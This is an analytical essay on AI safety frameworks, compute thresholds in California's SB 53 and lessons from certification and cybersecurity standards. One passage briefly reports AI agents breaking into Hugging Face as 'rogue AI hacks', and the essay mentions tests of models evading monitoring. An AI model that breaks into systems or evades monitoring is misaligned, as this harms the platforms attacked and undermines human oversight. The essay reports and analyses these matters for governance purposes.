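In the 2000s, websites could display seals to show visitors that they were trustworthy. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) argued that the organisations that issued some of these seals did little to check whether sites deserved them, which made the seals most attractive to untrustworthy sites.

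Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites' safety. According to Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, 5.4% of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a competing seal, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman judged it to have some, though limited, value.

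TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn its certificate and that every site had to make changes before it got one. Neither point is conclusive, because the right failure rate depends on how many bad sites apply. A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy, so a site could follow them and still do badly on SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

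The study shows selection, as with Cyber Essentials, but in the opposite direction. Careful firms were more likely to seek the UK certificate, while untrustworthy sites were more likely to have TRUSTe's seal. The study doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. TRUSTe and BBBOnline competed in the same market, but BBBOnline's standards did not fall to TRUSTe's level. How carefully a certifier checks its applicants seems to have mattered more than the number of certifiers, although two seals are too few to prove it.

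### Developers that write their own frameworks

Each frontier developer writes and interprets its own framework, and usually decides for itself whether it has complied. No independent body has to approve the result, so developers don't choose between a certifier that approves easily and one whose approval is more persuasive. Any credit a developer gets for being strict depends on outsiders being able to tell a strict framework from a lax one.

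People can learn little about a company from the fact that it has a framework unless they know how strict the framework is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tried to assess this by scoring 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100%. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

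Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The final column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best framework's practice on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
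| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The frameworks were weakest at looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet. Nine of the 12 scored zero, and the rest scored no more than 10%. All 12 scored below 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk the company would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. But most frameworks scored at least 50% for describing how the company decides whether to release a model.

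The totals are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative, because every practice counted in the higher figure already appears in some company's framework. Sixteen of the 65 best scores came from outside the five companies that the researchers counted as the leading developers. Variety has therefore produced ideas that most of the industry hasn't copied. However, some of them may have been easy for a company to promise because its models are too weak for the promise to be tested.

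Like the scores for the White House commitments, these scores depend on what companies publish, not on what they do. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without the usual test report, although it had committed to sharing test results. A threshold also earns credit for existing, even if it is too high to catch anything dangerous.

Rankings also depend on what the assessor looks at. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and they ranked G42 third. They disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

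### How developers have loosened their commitments

Two companies changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both dropped some firm commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the final August version, it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. The final version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks.

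Google DeepMind made its definitions less precise. One threshold had referred to AI that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", and it replaces the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification for its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they had learned that the old wording was wrong or wanted more flexibility. Google DeepMind's revised framework isn't necessarily less strict overall, since it covers more kinds of risk than any of the others.

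Other clauses make a company's safeguards depend on its competitors. OpenAI added one when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

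Google DeepMind's revised framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Under Anthropic's May 2025 framework, the company might similarly lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, but it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, explained its change at length.

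The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defends flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Critics reply that clauses that allow this flexibility could weaken standards across the industry, because each company's baseline falls when another lowers its own.

Suppose, for example, that developers take turns to release models, and that each accepts up to 10% more risk than the riskiest model already on the market. After seven releases, the accepted risk could nearly double (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), although no single release raised it by more than 10%. OpenAI's clause is safer in this respect, because a company that must stay more protective than its rival can move towards the rival's level of risk but not past it. This limit depends on OpenAI correctly judging the rival's safeguards, which it may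 not be able to inspect.

The companies' argument is strongest when an attacker could get the same help from another model. It is much weaker for a developer with a clear lead, because no other model offers the same help. It is also weaker for loss of control, since a competitor's carelessness does not make a developer's own model easier to control.

Anthropic's old commitment may also have been less firm than it sounded, because it already came with a provision on competitors. But a promise to pause gave employees and journalists something definite to hold the company to. A commitment to pause if the other leading developers did the same would have kept some of that pressure without requiring Anthropic to pause alone.

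### Whether the number of frameworks is to blame

These clauses refer to the systems that competitors release, not to the frameworks they publish. OpenAI would have the same reason to relax its safeguards if its competitor had no framework. Even if there were only two frontier developers, each with its own framework, each could still relax its safeguards in response to the other. Market competition therefore explains the clauses better than the number of frameworks does.

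Timing can't separate the two explanations, because the number of frameworks more than doubled during 2025 while competition between developers continued. Comparing developers would be a better test. If competition is the cause, developers with close rivals should loosen their commitments more than those without, and most often when a new model is about to cross a threshold. If the number of frameworks matters, developers should borrow weaker wording from each other even when under little pressure to release.

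Separate frameworks probably make it easier for developers to loosen their commitments. A developer can rewrite its own document without anyone else's agreement, and readers who have to follow 12 documents with different thresholds may not notice when a "will" becomes a "may". A single framework would solve this only if developers couldn't amend or leave it on their own. If they could, competition would put the same pressure on the shared document.

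The law may also discourage firm commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives the company a reason to keep its promises, but also to make fewer of them, since a company that says it "may" bring in outside testers can hardly violate its framework by not doing so. A minimum set by law would remove that incentive for whatever it covered, because a developer couldn't avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework.

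## How one standard wins and becomes hard to change

Companies can choose among frameworks only while several are in use. If each new user makes a framework more useful to the next user, an effect economists call increasing returns, that framework may drive out its rivals even if it isn't the best. Once it dominates, it can become locked in and hard to replace.

### A lead that grows by itself

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known model of this process. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the steps in detail. Organisations arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks standard A or standard B and keeps it. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them also gain from choosing a standard that many earlier arrivals have chosen.

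An organisation that prefers B gets a value of b + s·n(B) from B and a + s·n(A) from A. Here b is larger than a, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the gain from each one. It gives up its favourite and picks A when

n(A) − n(B) > (b − a)/s

If the preference gap b − a is 3 and the gain per adopter is 0.5, an adopter who prefers B switches to A once A leads by more than 6 adopters. From then on, both types choose A, and A's lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead.

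Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a running score of coin tosses. If both types have the same gap and gain, one standard gets seven ahead after 49 arrivals on average. Each standard starts with an even chance of winning. But if the first three arrivals all happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 71%, even though neither standard has changed.

The winning standard can also be worse than the alternative. Suppose organisations with the same tastes choose in turn between two standards, A and B. A is worth 4 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B is worth 3 and gains 0.5. The first organisation picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever picks B. The 21st user gets 6 from A but would have got 13 from B if the first 20 had chosen it.

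Subsidies work only if they come early or are large. In the first example, a subsidy of 2 is enough to make an organisation that prefers B indifferent between the two standards when A leads by 10, but it takes 12 when A leads by 30. Arthur adds that a government trying to keep both standards in use has little room for error, because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one can shift the whole market to the other standard.

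Arthur also says that both standards can survive if the gains from extra adopters level off. If popularity makes a standard less attractive, perhaps because its auditors are booked for months, new users will spread across both.

### Switching too slowly or too fast

Organisations in Arthur's basic model look only at what others have already chosen. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied buyers who care how many people will eventually use a product, so their expectations can decide which product wins. If most suppliers expect hospitals to ask for ISO/IEC 42001, they will get that certificate, and hospitals will find it easy to ask for. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable as more connecting lines use it.

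Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility, even when it would leave people better off overall, while firms with small networks tend to want it. By the same logic, a certifier with a popular label has little to gain from recognising a rival's.

Even organisations that would all prefer a new standard may stay with the old one. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, call this excess inertia and trace it to uncertainty about what others will do. Suppose two banks would each gain 5 if both moved to a better framework, but a bank that moved alone would lose 3. If one bank thinks the other will follow with probability q, it expects to gain 5q − 3(1 − q) by moving, which is positive only if q is more than 37.5%. Both banks could therefore want the change and still wait for each other indefinitely.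 Farrell and Saloner show that the problem disappears if the firms have the same preferences and know it, so a meeting may be enough to solve it.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) shows that an industry can also switch standards too fast. New users pick the newer standard because it suits them, and ignore the harm to older users, whose network stops growing. A small firm that has just trained its staff on one AI framework would be harmed in this way if its customers all began asking for another.

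### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged its letters in the 1870s to stop the typing bars from jamming, and Remington mass-produced his typewriter. Employers bought QWERTY typewriters because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because employers had the machines. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that this loop had kept a worse keyboard in use. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days.

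In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) challenged the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard. They found the Navy's report poorly designed and saw signs that Dvorak, who held the patent, had been involved in it. In a 1956 government test, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training on the Dvorak layout to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that if retraining paid off in ten days, any large employer could have profited by doing it.

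They conclude that harmful lock-in is rare. In their view, an old standard's survival is a problem only if people knew of a better one and the benefits of switching would have exceeded the costs. This is a sensible test, and the keyboard probably doesn't qualify as harmful lock-in under it.

Their argument that firms would have taken the profit is weaker for safety rules. An employer that retrains its typists keeps the gain, but a company that pays to adopt a better AI framework gets little of the benefit if the framework prevents harm to strangers. The company may therefore stay with a worse framework even when switching would be worthwhile for society.

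### What makes a framework more useful as it spreads

Some of the value of a risk framework comes from how many others use it. As more organisations adopt ISO/IEC 42001, more auditors train in it, consultants write templates for it and new employees arrive already knowing it. Customers start to name it in contracts. Legislators can encourage adoption further by citing a framework, as Colorado did in its original AI law.

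Crosswalks can work in either direction. They make a leading framework harder to replace if every smaller one maps to it, since a new leader would need a new set of maps. But they also make it safer to choose a less popular framework. If a crosswalk lets users of B enjoy a share θ of the benefit from A's adopters, and the reverse, an organisation that prefers B switches only when A's lead exceeds

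(b − a)/[s(1 − θ)]

With the earlier numbers, the necessary lead rises from more than 6 to more than 12 if θ is 0.5, and to more than 30 if θ is 0.8. The average number of arrivals before one framework takes over rises from 49 to 169 and then to 961. In a field with a few dozen companies, one framework might never take over.

The biggest difference from keyboards is that an organisation can follow several frameworks at once. A company might need A's certificate for its customers but prefer B's tests. Adding B brings an extra benefit of 3, so the company will add it if the extra work costs less than 3, however far ahead A is. The cost model for overlapping requirements suggests that a second framework adds little work when most of what it requires has already been done for the first. A framework that requires completely different evidence is more likely to fall out of use, even though the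 industry might learn more from it.

An organisation can also revise a framework without replacing it. NIST can rewrite its guidance and keep the name, the trained staff and its place in contracts. So the more serious danger for risk frameworks may be that a requirement spreads to many documents and stays there after the people who wrote it have changed their minds.

### The rule that passwords must expire

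This happened with the rule that people must change their passwords every few months. In 1985, the US Department of Defense recommended that no password last more than a year, and the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, published similar limits for federal agencies.

The department's guideline gave the chance of someone guessing a password during its lifetime as P = LR/S, where L is the lifetime, R is the number of guesses per unit of time and S is the number of possible passwords. Eight random lower-case letters give about 209 billion possibilities. An attacker making ten guesses a minute for a year has roughly a 1 in 40,000 chance of success. If the password expires after six months, the chance falls to 1 in 80,000.

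But the attacker can spend the other six months guessing the replacement, so the chance of getting in during the year is still about 1 in 40,000. Expiry hardly helps against someone who steals the file of scrambled passwords either, because at ten billion guesses a second they can try every possibility in 21 seconds. The better argument for the rule is that it locks out an attacker who already has the old password.

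The rule that passwords must expire spread widely. From its first version in 2004, the payment card standard required a new password every 90 days. A standard for the US electric grid set the limit at 15 months. NIST's own catalogue of security controls required federal agencies to set a maximum password lifetime but let them choose its length. All three standards that Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined for flaws had some version of the rule.

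In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested the argument that changing passwords locks out attackers. They obtained the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at a university that had required a new password every three months. They wrote a program that started from an old password and tried the changes people usually make, such as raising a final digit by one. For 17% of the accounts, it found the next password in fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on an ordinary login page. When it could test guesses against the file of scrambled passwords, it found 41% of the new passwords within seconds.

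These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers could study only passwords they had already cracked. They also imply that, on most accounts, expiry would have stopped an attacker who had five guesses. So the rule did some good, but much less than the people who wrote it had assumed. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, worked through the guessing mathematics and concluded that the advantage was minor at best. To get that advantage, everyone had to spend time inventing and remembering new passwords.

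In 2015, Britain's government security advisers recommended dropping the rule that passwords be changed periodically. NIST followed in June 2017, saying that organisations "should not" require periodic changes and advising them to force a change only if there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. In 2025, it strengthened "should not" to "shall not".

Other documents took much longer to change. NIST's catalogue of controls kept its maximum password lifetime until September 2020, more than three years after NIST's own guideline advised against one. Microsoft removed password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, calling it "ancient and obsolete". The payment card standard changed only in part, in March 2022. Where a password was the only protection, companies still had to enforce the 90-day limit unless they assessed the security of accounts in real time. The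 older version remained valid until March 2024, almost fourteen years after the experiment.

Password expiry looks like a real case of harmful persistence by Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because people knew of a better policy and switching meant little more than changing a setting. Increasing returns had little to do with it, since one company's expiring passwords don make another company's passwords safer. Slow revision and fear of blame are more likely causes. Officials who remove a control may be blamed for the next breach, and few people complain if they keep it.

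The problem was worse for organisations that had to follow several frameworks. A company can stop forcing password changes only when the last framework that applies to it drops the rule. If five frameworks apply and each has an independent 80% chance of having dropped the rule by a given date, the company has only a 33% chance of being able to stop by then. But having several authorities also let Britain act before NIST did. A single world standard would have freed every company at the same time, but perhaps later.

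### One number in several laws

One requirement in AI law has spread in much the same way. Under several laws, whether a model is covered depends on how much computation was used to train it, and the most common American threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Legislators like such thresholds because developers can estimate the figure before training starts and more computation has generally produced more capable models.

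The number first appeared as a stopgap in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary defined them, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department proposed reporting rules but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

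By then California legislators had put the number in a 2024 bill, SB 1047. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the executive order's wording, if the training also cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that smaller models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, the state's current frontier AI law, which uses the same number. New York's law uses it too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says the law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

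The number survived each move, but the power to change it became weaker.

| Text | Threshold (operations) | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | European Commission |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10²⁶, plus $100 million in training costs | A state agency, by regulation |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Only the legislature |

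The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required the agency to update the definition every year from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 but may only recommend changes, the National Law Review explains.

### Models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, included the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, announced it the same day, and that outsiders had long assumed much higher figures.

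Counting computation differently would not bring these models back under SB 53. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the law includes computation from fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. Anthropic's figure also includes later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by McCandlish. A reply to that post points out that "most" still allows the company's largest models to be above the threshold.

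The threshold has become outdated mainly because algorithms have improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when Biden signed the order could be matched with about 4 × 10²⁴ in December 2026. Their estimate has wide error bars and covers only the main training run, so the true change could be quite different. But even at a much slower rate, a fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models.

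Some lawyers expected the opposite. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) said that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold and so widen the law's scope. Both problems can occur together, because an inefficient developer may cross the threshold with a mediocre model while an efficient developer stays under it with a better model.

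### Which duties still apply

A company's duties under SB 53 depend first on whether it counts as a frontier developer and then, for most duties, on whether a particular model counts as a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If its revenue is also above $500 million, it has to publish a safety framework. Anthropic would therefore remain covered by the law as long as one of its models exceeded the compute threshold.

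But the framework has to cover only the company's frontier models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* applies the same limit to the report a developer publishes with a new release, its duties to report safety incidents, and its assessments of the dangers of using its models internally. Anthropic can choose to cover its smaller models in its framework, but the definition doesn't require it to. A company that trained equally capable models without crossing the threshold that defines a frontier model would have none of these duties.

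The EU's law covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, including, according to an explanatory passage in the law, those used to generate artificial training data. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it, and some basic duties apply even to general-purpose models without systemic risk. The EU's definition therefore probably covers many of the Claude models that California's misses, though Anthropic hasn't published a training computation figure for each one.

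In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in seemed to confirm that California's threshold was too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

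A lower compute threshold might not have helped. SB 53 also limits most reportable incidents to those that cause certain harms, such as death or injury, so a break-in that injured nobody could fall outside the definition whatever the size of the model. California may need to change its definition of an incident as well as its compute threshold.

### Changing the number

The threshold has survived criticism so far, but it is less firmly fixed than the password rule was. Some of the companies it applies to want a stricter law. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, even though McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face break-in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November,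 the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

California would also lose little by lowering its threshold first. If New York kept 10²⁶, a developer could use California's lower figure in both states, since the two rules would differ only in strictness. Sharing a number saves lawyers some work, but abandoning it would cause far less trouble than abandoning a shared keyboard layout or railway gauge. The main obstacle to changing it is that the legislature has to pass another law.

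*Trust but Verify* says that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 tries to avoid this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence but letting them design their own safeguards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Yet a flexible law can still depend on a rigid definition of who has to follow it. If that definition wrongly excludes a model, the state loses some of the evidence it would need to notice the mistake.

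Replacing computation with another single measure could create a similar problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to solve problems and follow instructions. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubted that pretraining loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computation alone.

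Kaplan objects that later training can raise a model's abilities with almost no change in loss. According to Faisal, Kaplan compared three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose losses were between about 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index of general capability, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Kaplan would combine a capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

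Capability scores also become outdated, because models get better at a test and testers have to replace it, and nobody can score a model before it is trained. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which developers should notify a regulator in advance, if someone can add a dangerous model that falls below it, as the European Commission can. That power makes companies less certain which rules apply to them, and it works only if the regulator has staff who can recognise such a model.

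Lowering the threshold would be a quick but temporary improvement. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a tenfold cut offsets about 27 months of progress. A threshold lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in January 2027 would be as outdated by spring 2029 as the old one was when it was replaced.

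## How cybersecurity rules have been harmonized, and with what results

California can lower its own threshold by passing one law. Making several authorities' rules consistent is harder, because each has to give up its own wording, its own form or its right to check for itself. In cybersecurity, card companies merged their rules, governments merged theirs and agreed to accept each other's certificates, banks mapped thousands of rules to a shared core, and the US Congress tried to organise incident reports around one agency. Some of these efforts removed a lot of duplicate work, but it is much less clear whether any prevented attacks.

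### One standard for payment cards

By the early 2000s, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had a security programme for the shops and processing companies that handled its cards. The programmes covered mostly the same topics, such as firewalls, encryption and who could see card numbers. But a shop that took all five cards had to read five sets of rules, and might have to prove the same thing to each card company separately.

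The card companies didn't need a law to merge these rules because they could enforce them through contracts. A shop takes cards under a contract with a bank, which has its own contract with the card company. If the shop breaks the security rules, the card company can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop. Few shops that object can afford to stop taking cards.

In December 2004 the companies aligned their requirements in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), one of the three standards that Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues searched for flaws. The standard has twelve broad requirements with a few hundred detailed ones beneath them. In 2006 the five companies set up a joint council to revise the standard and approve the assessors who check compliance. But each company kept enforcing the standard itself. Visa applies its strictest checks to shops with more than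 6 million transactions a year, while American Express applies its strictest checks from 2.5 million.

The biggest gain for shops was that one assessment could satisfy all five companies. In the earlier example of five overlapping frameworks, accepting a single proof cut the total from 308 hours to 180.

Companies adopted the standard quickly once the card companies pressed them. Visa offered banks $20 million in incentives and threatened fines, and reported that about three-quarters of the largest US merchants had proved their compliance by the end of 2007, up from a small minority in early 2006. But when Verizon, which sells assessments against the standard, checked companies between their annual validations, it found that only 55% fully met the standard in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. These figures suggest that many companies stopped meeting some requirements after their annual validation.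 They don't mean that most companies were insecure, because missing one control out of hundreds counts as a failure.

Some certified companies had large breaches. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments, passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that thieves had been copying card data from its network. They took about 130 million card numbers in total. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and put it back about two months later. A senior Visa official said at the time that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant when the breach happened.

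That is weaker evidence for the standard than it appears, because investigators who already know how the thieves got in will search a company far more thoroughly than an annual assessor does, and among hundreds of controls they can nearly always find one that had lapsed. If 28% of companies are compliant at any moment and compliance makes no difference, the chance that ten breached companies in a row are all non-compliant is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. But that calculation assumes that investigators and assessors are equally strict. A fair test would send the same investigators to both breached and unbreached companies, without telling them which were which.

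The merger made the standard harder to evaluate because every shop that accepted cards came under the same rules at about the same time. Researchers had no similar shops under different rules to compare them with. They did have such a comparison for breach-notification laws, because states adopted those one by one.

Retailers also complained that the card companies had written rules for everyone but themselves. In 2007 the National Retail Federation, a trade association, objected that shops had to protect card numbers they would rather not keep, and that they kept them largely because the card companies' procedures for disputed payments required it. Chip cards instead make stolen data less useful, because the chip produces a new code for each payment and a thief can't make a working copy of the card from the data. Card companies didn't put serious pressure on US shops to accept chips until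 October 2015, years after most of Europe had switched. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at the shops that had upgraded, though some criminals moved to online shopping, where the chip doesn't help.

Chips were expensive for shops too, so the retailers weren't simply asking for the cheaper option. But the episode shows a weakness of harmonization by dominant buyers. They can make thousands of companies follow one standard within a few years, but they have less reason to require changes that they or their partners would have to pay for.

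### One set of criteria for security products

Governments faced a similar problem with the products they bought. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for judging the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Government evaluators examined each product and assigned it a class, from D for minimal protection up to A1, which required a mathematically verified design.

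*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how hard it was to apply even one set of criteria consistently. Lipner had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and worked for companies whose products were evaluated. An early draft gave IBM's RACF, a product that controls access to mainframe computers, as an example of class C2, but the evaluators later put it in C1. Vendors and evaluators argued about the meaning of terms such as "named object" in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also came to demand design documents that the criteria didn't mention for the lower classes. Between 1984 and 1998, they completed 76 evaluations, including repeat evaluations.

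The US scheme was open only to US vendors, so other countries created their own. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK wrote the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), and Canada wrote separate criteria. ITSEC separated what a product does from how confident a buyer can be that it does it, whereas each Orange Book class combined the two. Lipner writes that vendors who wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic had to have their products evaluated twice.

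The governments could fix this because they ran the schemes themselves and were important customers. They began talks in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade they had replaced the Orange Book and ITSEC with one document, the Common Criteria, which is also an ISO standard. It largely follows the European design. A vendor writes a "security target" that lists what its product is supposed to protect against, and chooses one of seven assurance levels, which determine how thoroughly a laboratory must examine the product. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

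The countries also agreed to recognize each other's certificates. *As You Like It*, by atsec, a company that tests products under the criteria, dates this agreement to 1998. The agreement originally covered levels 1 to 4. In the US scheme's early years, a level 4 evaluation took one to two years and cost $300,000 to $750,000. A vendor that would have paid $500,000 in each of three countries could instead pay once and save $1 million.

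GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) examined how this worked in the United States, where the government had required evaluated products for national security systems since 2002. By February 2006, 22 countries had joined the arrangement and buyers could choose from 247 products. Officials said evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors the auditors visited said evaluations had improved how they developed software. However, a vendor could also deal with a flawed feature by leaving it out of the evaluation.

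Delays in approval offset part of the gain. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten said that the approved versions weren't the latest ones and seven said that products they needed weren't on the list. A Cisco manager quoted in Nextgov's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006) said that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Old versions are a security risk because they may lack fixes for flaws that attackers already know about.

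Nobody could say whether the benefits outweighed the costs. GAO found that the US scheme had no measures of its effectiveness. The laboratories had records of the flaws they found and the fixes that followed, but the scheme's managers hadn't collected them because of the laboratories' nondisclosure agreements with vendors.

### Choosing the laboratory

Government staff did the evaluations under the Orange Book, but under the Common Criteria the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that this encourages vendors to look for a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Governments license the laboratories and can withdraw a licence for poor work. But the researchers knew of no case in which a government had done so, and laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business.

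Mutual recognition adds to this temptation. If a certificate from any of 22 countries is valid in all of them, a country that supervises its laboratories loosely can affect buyers in the others. Those buyers can't avoid the problem by trusting only their own government's scheme.

In the best-known failure that Murdoch and colleagues describe, UK banks used a card terminal that its sellers advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could cut a small hole in the case, hook a paperclip onto a wire and record customers' PINs and card details. The researchers asked which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and nobody would tell them. It later emerged that a licensed laboratory had looked at the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work. The banks' association called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction few shopkeepers would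 notice. The terminal is therefore evidence of what can happen without government review, but we can learn little from it about how well that review works.

Other failures involved properly certified products. *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (2026) lists three critical vulnerabilities (ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva) that researchers discovered in products certified at high levels. ROCA caused chips to produce weak encryption keys, and in 2017 it forced Estonia to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

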